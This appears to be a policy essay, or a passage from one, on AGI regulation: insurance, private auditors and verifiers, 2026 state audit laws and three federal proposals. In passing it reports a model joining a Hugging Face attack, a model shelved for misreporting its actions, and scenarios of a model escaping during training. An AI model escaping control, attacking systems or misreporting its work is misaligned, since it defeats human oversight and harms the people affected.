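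Compulsory insurance can help with smaller harms, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But if the law required that company to buy $50 billion of cover, the early release would add only about $5 million to a fair premium, which is far too little to deter the release. An insurer ignores any loss above the policy's limit, just as the company ignores any loss above its own worth, and after an extinction no one would be left to make a claim. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for catastrophes caused by AGI.

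Nuclear power shows how much insurance can cover. Each American reactor operator buys $500 million of cover, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Together these would provide about $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion.

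The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a small accident could easily have been an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, while the company can still pay. This would give companies a reason to worry about near misses. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm.

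### Regulators that companies hire

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want private companies to do most of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. They think governments can't hire enough engineers or invent the tools that AI regulation needs, and that if industry sets its own standards, nobody whom the public elects has chosen them. Their main example is preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons:

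1. The government sets the outcome. Testers must give "high confidence" that even a skilled attacker couldn't get dangerous help from the model.
2. It announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
3. Testing companies apply for licences, and an expert group decides whether their methods are good enough.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed tester and pays it. Testers compete on price and convenience, since all of them have to achieve the same outcome.
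5. The tester writes the detailed requirements and monitors the developer. The government may also authorise it to impose fines.
6. The expert group keeps checking the testers' work, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

A tester can change its methods without waiting for a new law, which makes slow legislatures less of a problem. It can also pay market salaries and work in several countries, each of which decides whether to license it.

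Hadfield and Clark expect the scheme to make the government's job easier, since it might watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But there are only a few frontier developers, so the government might have to watch as many regulators as there are developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three customers can't support a competitive market. The government would still need experts who can tell a good tester from a bad one, so the scheme would only reduce its shortage of staff.

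Measuring outcomes is even harder. Officials can count car crashes and revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers have too many, but they can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose a worthless tester oversees five developers for ten years, and each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of no catastrophe is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, so the tester would probably have a perfect record. The expert group would have to judge the tester's methods instead of its results, which takes the kind of expertise the scheme was meant to reduce the need for.

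Ball borrowed much from an earlier version of this idea but made it voluntary. In his scheme, a government commission licenses private bodies, and each body writes its own safety standards and audits its members every year. A developer that joins can't be sued when a customer misuses its model to harm someone, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer can also choose not to join, but then it doesn't get this protection from lawsuits. The commission has no broad power to make rules, which limits political interference.

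Ball's scheme protects developers who join from lawsuits over customers' misuse, but they remain liable if their own model escapes. A developer mainly worried about losing control of AGI therefore gains little from joining, though a private body could still make good containment a condition of membership. The protection also removes a reason to be careful, so if the private body is lax, the public could be less safe than under ordinary liability.

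### What happened with credit ratings

Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies did a similar job. A bank that wanted to sell securities paid an agency such as Moody's to grade them, and government rules let investors such as banks hold less capital against highly graded ones. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given that grade that year, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

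Hadfield and Clark blame a lack of oversight. The law deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally supervised them. Both private schemes would have more oversight, since officials could take away a licence.

But the agencies also had a reason to please the banks that paid them, and neither scheme removes that incentive. A bank that expected a poor grade could go to another agency. Competition seems to have made this worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the two largest agencies gave higher grades that were worse at predicting default. Hadfield and Clark rely on competition to improve private regulators, but this works only if the government can detect a regulator that has lowered its standards to win customers.

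Ball proposes a penalty to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If a body negligently overlooked one member's failings, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its members would lose their legal protection. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body it knew was careless. But the penalty may be too severe to impose. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, leaving only four large firms to audit the world's biggest companies. American prosecutors have since been reluctant to risk losing another. If every leading AI developer belonged to the same body, officials would face a similar problem in deciding whether to revoke its licence.

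*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a simpler way to make auditors report truthfully. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their work. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Measuring pollution is much easier than judging an AI model, but the reasons to lie are similar, and a law could copy the central fund at little cost.

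### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting up training.

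An auditor must show competence and employ or hire people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without copying them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

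These terms are stricter than those the rating agencies worked under, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Although it can't withhold the fee over an unfavorable report, it can hire a different auditor the next year. The act doesn't provide for the state to license auditors or recheck their work. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, though their support doesn't by itself count against it.

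| Arrangement | Must companies take part? | Who picks the checker? | What does the checker apply? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The company, from a licensed list | Its own methods for reaching the government's outcome | A government expert group |
| Ball | No | The company, from a licensed list | Its own standards | A government commission |
| Rating agencies before 2008 | In practice, for many securities | The seller | Its own methods | Almost nobody |
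| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large | The company | The act and the company's own safety plan | Nobody in particular |

The auditor in Illinois mainly checks whether the developer has the required plan and follows it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It has no duty to judge whether the plan would prevent a catastrophe, so a developer that follows a weak plan could pass.

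On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which a state agency will certify "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the law requires these organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports.

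SB 813 shares an origin with Ball's proposal. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that an early version might have protected the developers of certified models in lawsuits. The senator's account of the final law mentions no such protection. If the law has none, developers have less reason to take part, though they might still want a certificate to reassure customers.

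The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations, and paying for their work could be difficult. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor that can't afford its own tools depends on the company it is investigating, even if it is impartial, as METR may have been.

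### Evaluators inside the companies

A yearly audit can miss a lot at a company that trains models continuously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work within the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September both companies signed the White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

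Evaluators who work inside a company can see unreleased models and question the staff, so they could catch a problem well before an annual auditor would. The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants for the same reason. But inspectors on site can still miss problems. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion while dozens of government examiners worked in the bank. Managers had told the examiners little about the trades, and the examiners had not followed up on some warning signs.

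Embedded evaluators also risk cultural capture, since they spend every day with the people they are supposed to criticise. The companies' promises would be worth more if the public knew who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can watch training runs, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. A law could settle these points and stop a company from dismissing the evaluators.

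### Keeping a rule up to date

An expiry date ends a bad rule that nobody gets round to repealing, but it can also end a good one. In July 2023 the American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because the Senate didn't renew it in time, although both parties and much of the industry supported it. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 dangerous sites. A safer design would let emergency powers expire quickly and keep reporting duties in force until somebody repeals them.

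Letting officials adjust a threshold avoids the wait for a new law. In Illinois, officials can only recommend changes, and their first report is due by January 2029, about 30 months after the governor signed the act. More efficient training will probably have weakened the threshold by then. Letting officials lower it themselves would help, but companies would then lobby them to raise it. A legislature can limit this by stating what the threshold is for and requiring officials to publish their reasons for any change.

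Regulators could also use AI to keep up with AI. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on administrative law, which deals with agencies that know more than the legislatures that created them and may drift from their purpose. Under this law, Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, the agency has to give the real reasons for its decisions, and the public can comment before a rule takes effect. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. For example, a model could research where to set the threshold for closer testing, and an accountable official would accept or reject its answer. Some decisions, such as the military's use of autonomous AI, might need to stay largely with people.

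This could reduce the workload of an agency with 36 staff, though Caputo presents it as a preliminary sketch. The legal analogy is weakest where it relies on the reasons given for a decision. A court can question officials and read their emails, but a model may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for reading a model's internal workings will eventually make AI easier to check than people. Until then, an official who can't follow the analysis may approve whatever the model recommends. The agency would probably also be using a model from a company it regulates.

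### Selling shares in AGI

Bostrom's open global investment model addresses the danger that a government will seize AGI for itself. AGI companies would sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes, and powerful shareholders around the world would lose money if it broke that promise. The companies could also put some data centres abroad, where the host government couldn't easily take them.

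Bostrom also argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. It is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, by his estimate, compared with about 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else.

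The host government would still have to enforce safety rules. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly, so officials might have to work inside the company or sit on a board that monitors it continuously. Investors would have a reason to resist safety rules that reduce their profits. Promises to protect investors can also make a legitimate shutdown expensive. In 2021, for example, Germany agreed to pay power companies about €2.4 billion to settle claims over its decision to close their nuclear plants early. Bostrom would let the host government halt unsafe development, but it would be wise to write that exception into the terms before anyone buys a share.

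### If training itself is the danger

Most of these instruments take effect when a company releases a model or after something has gone wrong. Suppose that during training a model becomes able to escape, and people have one month to notice and stop it. An auditor who visits on one random day a year has about an 8 per cent chance of visiting in that month. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally, but a summary could easily arrive too late.

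SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't require developers to get permission before training. A legislature could require a private tester to certify each large training run before it starts, but this would be licensing with private examiners. Private examiners would have the same difficulty as public ones, since nobody can yet calculate how likely an unfinished AGI is to go wrong.

Light rules can easily pass the break-even test and still leave most of the danger in place. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and a disclosure law has a 50 per cent chance of lowering it by 0.4 percentage points, the law lowers the chance by 0.2 points on average, to 9.8 per cent. That reduction is well worth the paperwork.

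The information these rules produce may matter more than their direct effect. If dangerous models cause small accidents first, incident reports and whistleblowers could give legislators evidence for a stronger law, provided there is time to pass it. But if there is no clear sign of danger before a catastrophe, a government could prevent the catastrophe only if it had the power to stop a training run that no one had yet proved dangerous.

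## Three American proposals of 2026 put to the test

In the summer and autumn of 2026, American politicians proposed three very different responses to the danger of AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause the training of large models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want licensed private organisations to check the biggest developers, and would let the commerce secretary stop a model in an emergency. President Trump preferred an accord in which six companies promise to check themselves.

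Neither bill had become law by December. The Obernolte-Trahan bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and Trahan was still rewriting it in November. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, perhaps with changes. The accord has applied since the companies signed it on 29 September, but it is only a promise.

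### A ban with a pause attached

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell these systems. Developers would submit plans before starting work and get final approval before any public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

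A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains.

Sanders says that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. Casar says that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some people inside AI companies agree. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

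The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also complained on 3 September that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop if AI advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep the promise. The complaint was unfair to OpenAI, which had just halted some of its training for two weeks, but fairer to Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge in February.

Even some people who fear superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Others oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Trump rejects the aim itself. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

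### Private verifiers and an emergency brake

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives larger developers more duties. Each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
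| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire a yearly auditor; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

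Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier has to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. It sends its report to the developer and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes first. The under secretary licenses the verifiers and can order extra assessments.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company is still developing it or uses it only internally. Like the Illinois law, the bill sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a violent or property crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

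The Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill because industry specialists would do most of the work and officials would step in only when danger was imminent. Fathom, which was behind California's voluntary scheme, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, wants uniform standards instead of fifty sets of state rules, according to a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

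### What the six companies promised

The accord has four layers, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its wording. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

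Mark Zuckerberg said the accord should make people more confident that AI will work as intended. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less favorably: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies will meet to agree on standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord's text does accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

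The accord and the state laws make up much of the baseline for any federal bill. The baseline also includes a voluntary scheme, set up by a June executive order, for showing new models to the government before release. Outsiders can't judge how much that scheme adds because its terms were still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release them.

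### The answers side by side

| Question | Superintelligence ban | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it definite enough to enforce? | The 10^25 line is, but the definition of superintelligence isn't | The deadlines are, but "acceptable" and "imminent" risk aren't | No, since each company decides what its controls should be |
| Could the agency apply it? | It could enforce the pause, but would need many experts to grant charters | Private verifiers would do most of the work, under an office with no assured budget | No agency has to |
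| Who gains commercially? | Foreign rivals, makers of smaller models, and companies with good models already on sale | Verifiers, and large developers that want one national rule | The signatories, if it puts off a law |
| What power does the state gain? | It can refuse any large model and have a company dissolved | It can stop a model for up to 45 days before most court challenges | None by law |
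| Where could the work go? | Abroad, or below the 10^25 line | To developers with little revenue, or below the 10^26 line | To companies that didn't sign |
| How would a mistake be corrected? | The department could revise its rules, but only Congress could lift the ban | Orders expire and verifiers can lose their licences | A company can change its practice at any time |

### Defining superintelligence

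Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the bill as first described would have outlawed Astra.

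By the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they had narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports. This is a large change, because the earlier wording covered AGI and the later wording is closer to superintelligence, and it suggests that the sponsors hadn't fully decided what to ban.

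Prosecutors would still have trouble with the new wording. The summaries don't specify whether an AI has to beat an average person or the best expert, and it could do one years before the other. Two experts could count "domains" differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and they would closely examine one that carries a 20-year sentence.

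The definition also covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, which nobody can safely test for. Officials would have to rely on warning signs, and the bill lists some, including an AI's ability to help design weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. These are more practical to test for, but deception is a broad category. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't reliably tell users what it had done, and a strict official could call that deception.

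On 29 September, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The bill's own definition would still apply in court, but a voter who hears about a ban on "superintelligence" might now reasonably think it covers every chatbot.

The 10^25 threshold is much clearer, and at first it would determine most of what the pause covers. It is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and a company could reach it with about $14 million of rented chips, so the pause would stop many developers who are far from the frontier. Casar is right that it wouldn't stop all AI, but a legislator might ask why it has to stop so much of it.

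### How much risk a verifier may accept

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This comes close to making the break-even rule law and having a private company do the calculation.

Suppose a verifier accepts a developer's forecast that its model will prevent a tenth of the world's deaths for ten years. That would save about 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of 8 billion. If the verifier counts only people alive now, it could approve a model with a 0.7 per cent chance of killing everyone. A verifier that also counts future generations would reject the same model. The bill doesn't specify whether verifiers should count future generations, so the under secretary would have to decide when licensing them. Congress could instead set a maximum risk that no benefit can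 justify exceeding.

When a verifier finds a developer's precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then gives its opinion of that response. But the bill sets no clear penalty for a developer that answers and does very little, although the under secretary's regulations might add one. The developer must publish a redacted version of the verifier's report, so it would face some embarrassment.

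The commerce secretary would usually need to find a "present or impending" catastrophic risk before forcing a change. That standard is sensible for a model caught attacking a power grid, but it is much harder to meet for an AGI that passes its tests and whose goals nobody understands, the case that most worries people who fear losing control of AI.

The size test has a gap too. A company that spent $10 billion building AGI and sold nothing would need neither a published safety plan nor a verifier, because both duties depend on revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that aims straight for superintelligence may have very little to sell. The secretary could still stop its model in an emergency, but would know less about it. Removing the revenue test would close this gap.

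The bill handles incidents better than the Illinois law does, because it requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

### Staffing two new offices

The president would have a lot of influence over how long Sanders and Casar's pause lasts, because it ends only when the department is "fully staffed" and has issued its rules. A president who wanted to keep AI halted could leave posts empty. One who disliked the pause, as Trump surely would, could approve a tiny staff and a short rulebook within weeks. A minimum number of qualified staff would make it harder to end the pause early, and a final date would limit how long a president could prolong it.

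The Senate could also delay the department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013, because opponents wanted to weaken the bureau first. A similar fight over a secretary of AI could extend a pause meant to last months to several years.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because its duties would start whether or not the office was ready. The bill specifies little about the office itself, as the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. It provides for the commerce secretary to appoint the under secretary, but doesn't set a budget, staff size or special pay for experts. The fees developers pay would cover only the cost of registering them. Yet within 180 days the office would have to write rules for safety plans, verifiers and deciding when a changed model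 needs a new assessment.

The office needs experts all the more because developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once chose and paid credit-rating agencies. The under secretary is supposed to stop verifiers from being lenient with their customers, and must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, but an office without experts would struggle to detect either problem.

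Victims couldn't be relied on to hold verifiers to account either. If a catastrophic risk materialised, they could sue a licensed verifier only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection is justified, because a small firm could never insure itself against a catastrophe. But credit-rating agencies had similar protection, and capping damages instead would leave verifiers with more to lose.

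### Would officials gain power or lose it?

The FRONTIER Act would give officials a new power and restrict one they already use. The commerce secretary could stop a model at once with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A developer could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Final orders would last 90 days, but the secretary could renew them with new findings. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

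In return, this would become the only lawful way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The officials who took Fable 5 offline by private letter in June would have had to state their reasons, tell Congress within three days and show Anthropic their evidence if the company asked for a hearing.

The protection has limits. The Fable order lasted 18 days. A provisional order could last more than twice as long, and until a final order was issued, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. Officials could also cite a different reason, such as export control, to argue that the restriction doesn't apply. Someone who worries about arbitrary power should want the bill to cover every order that takes a model offline for safety or security reasons, whatever officials call it.

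The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be far more powerful. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, decide who gets a charter and supervise the destruction of any system it considered superintelligent. The president could normally fire its secretary at will. Given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, a president could plausibly hint that a company's charter depends on cooperating with the armed forces.

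It is also unclear whether the ban would bind the government. According to the sponsors' summary, it would apply to any "person or entity", but American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. Unless the final text clearly covers federal agencies, the ban could leave the Pentagon as the only lawful builder. The FRONTIER Act also does little to restrain the government's own AI, because it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

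### If other countries keep going

The ban's biggest weakness is that it begins before other countries have agreed to anything. If the pause lasted three years and foreign developers kept their present speed, China would go from four months behind to 32 months ahead. Chip controls could slow foreign developers a lot, and the bill calls for export controls as well as treaties, but it doesn't require either to be in place before the pause begins.

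Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That history supports a treaty more than stopping first. Reagan began placing new missiles in Europe in 1983 and gave them up only when the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap its own. A pause that began only when China accepted a similar one would follow his example more closely, though China might never accept.

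The FRONTIER Act gives companies less reason to leave, since most of its duties are affordable for a company with billions in revenue. Work is more likely to fall below the act's threshold than to move elsewhere. The under secretary may raise the 10^26 threshold but can't lower it, and if training keeps getting more efficient, it will need to go down, not up. Small companies would fear a power to lower it, but Congress could protect them by keeping the spending test.

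The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own new duties on developers in areas such as safety plans, audits and incident reports. That would probably block important parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The override would take effect immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish federal safety plans and longer to hire a verifier. Until then, the law could be weaker than if Congress had done nothing. The simplest fix is to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

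### Which unknown decides each case

Under the break-even rule, the case for the ban depends mainly on how likely it is to backfire, which is unknown. The ban could remove a lot of danger if China slowed down too, but could add some if it handed the lead to less careful developers. Nobody knows how fast those developers would move without American models to copy and American chips to buy. The length of the ban also matters, because a longer one would delay medicines and other benefits more.

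If Congress repairs the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws, the bill adds little risk. Whether it does more good than harm then depends mostly on whether a verifier would notice a dangerous model and whether the secretary would act in time. Better funding for the under secretary would make both more likely.

The accord isn't a law, and companies were already doing some of what they promised. Its effect on Congress matters most. If the audits find serious problems, they could help Congress pass a good law. But if politicians cite the accord as a reason to wait, the delay could do more harm than the accord does good by improving a few companies' controls.

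### Two readers, opposite verdicts

Two readers could accept all these facts and still disagree, because they weigh the dangers differently. If lost benefits are small enough to ignore, the ban is worth having when

w / b > k / h

where w and b are the chances that it works and backfires, and h and k are the risks it would then remove and add.

A reader who expects AGI to cause extinction within a few years will put h very high. If k is only half of h, the ban is worth having even if it is somewhat more likely to backfire than to work. This reader may welcome the condition that the department be fully staffed, because no company could train a larger model while officials were unprepared. They would find the FRONTIER Act too weak, since it allows training to continue until somebody can show an imminent danger. They would also see its restriction on the president as a drawback, because it could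 delay an official whose alarm was justified.

Someone who mainly fears state power will put k higher than h. If k is three times h, the ban must be more than three times as likely to work as to backfire to do more good than harm. Such a reader would see the staffing condition as a way for a president to keep an entire industry closed, and might consider the restriction on emergency orders the best clause in the FRONTIER Act.

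Either reader could change position on the ban while keeping the same fear. The reader who fears extinction should oppose the ban if foreign developers would catch up quickly and be less careful, because k would then include a higher risk of extinction. The reader who fears the state could accept a narrower ban that applied to the armed forces, let courts review every refusal, and expired unless Congress renewed it.

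The accord gives officials no new legal powers, which may make it seem the natural choice for someone who distrusts the government. But it also leaves officials' existing powers in place, so the commerce department could still send another developer the kind of letter it sent to Anthropic in June.
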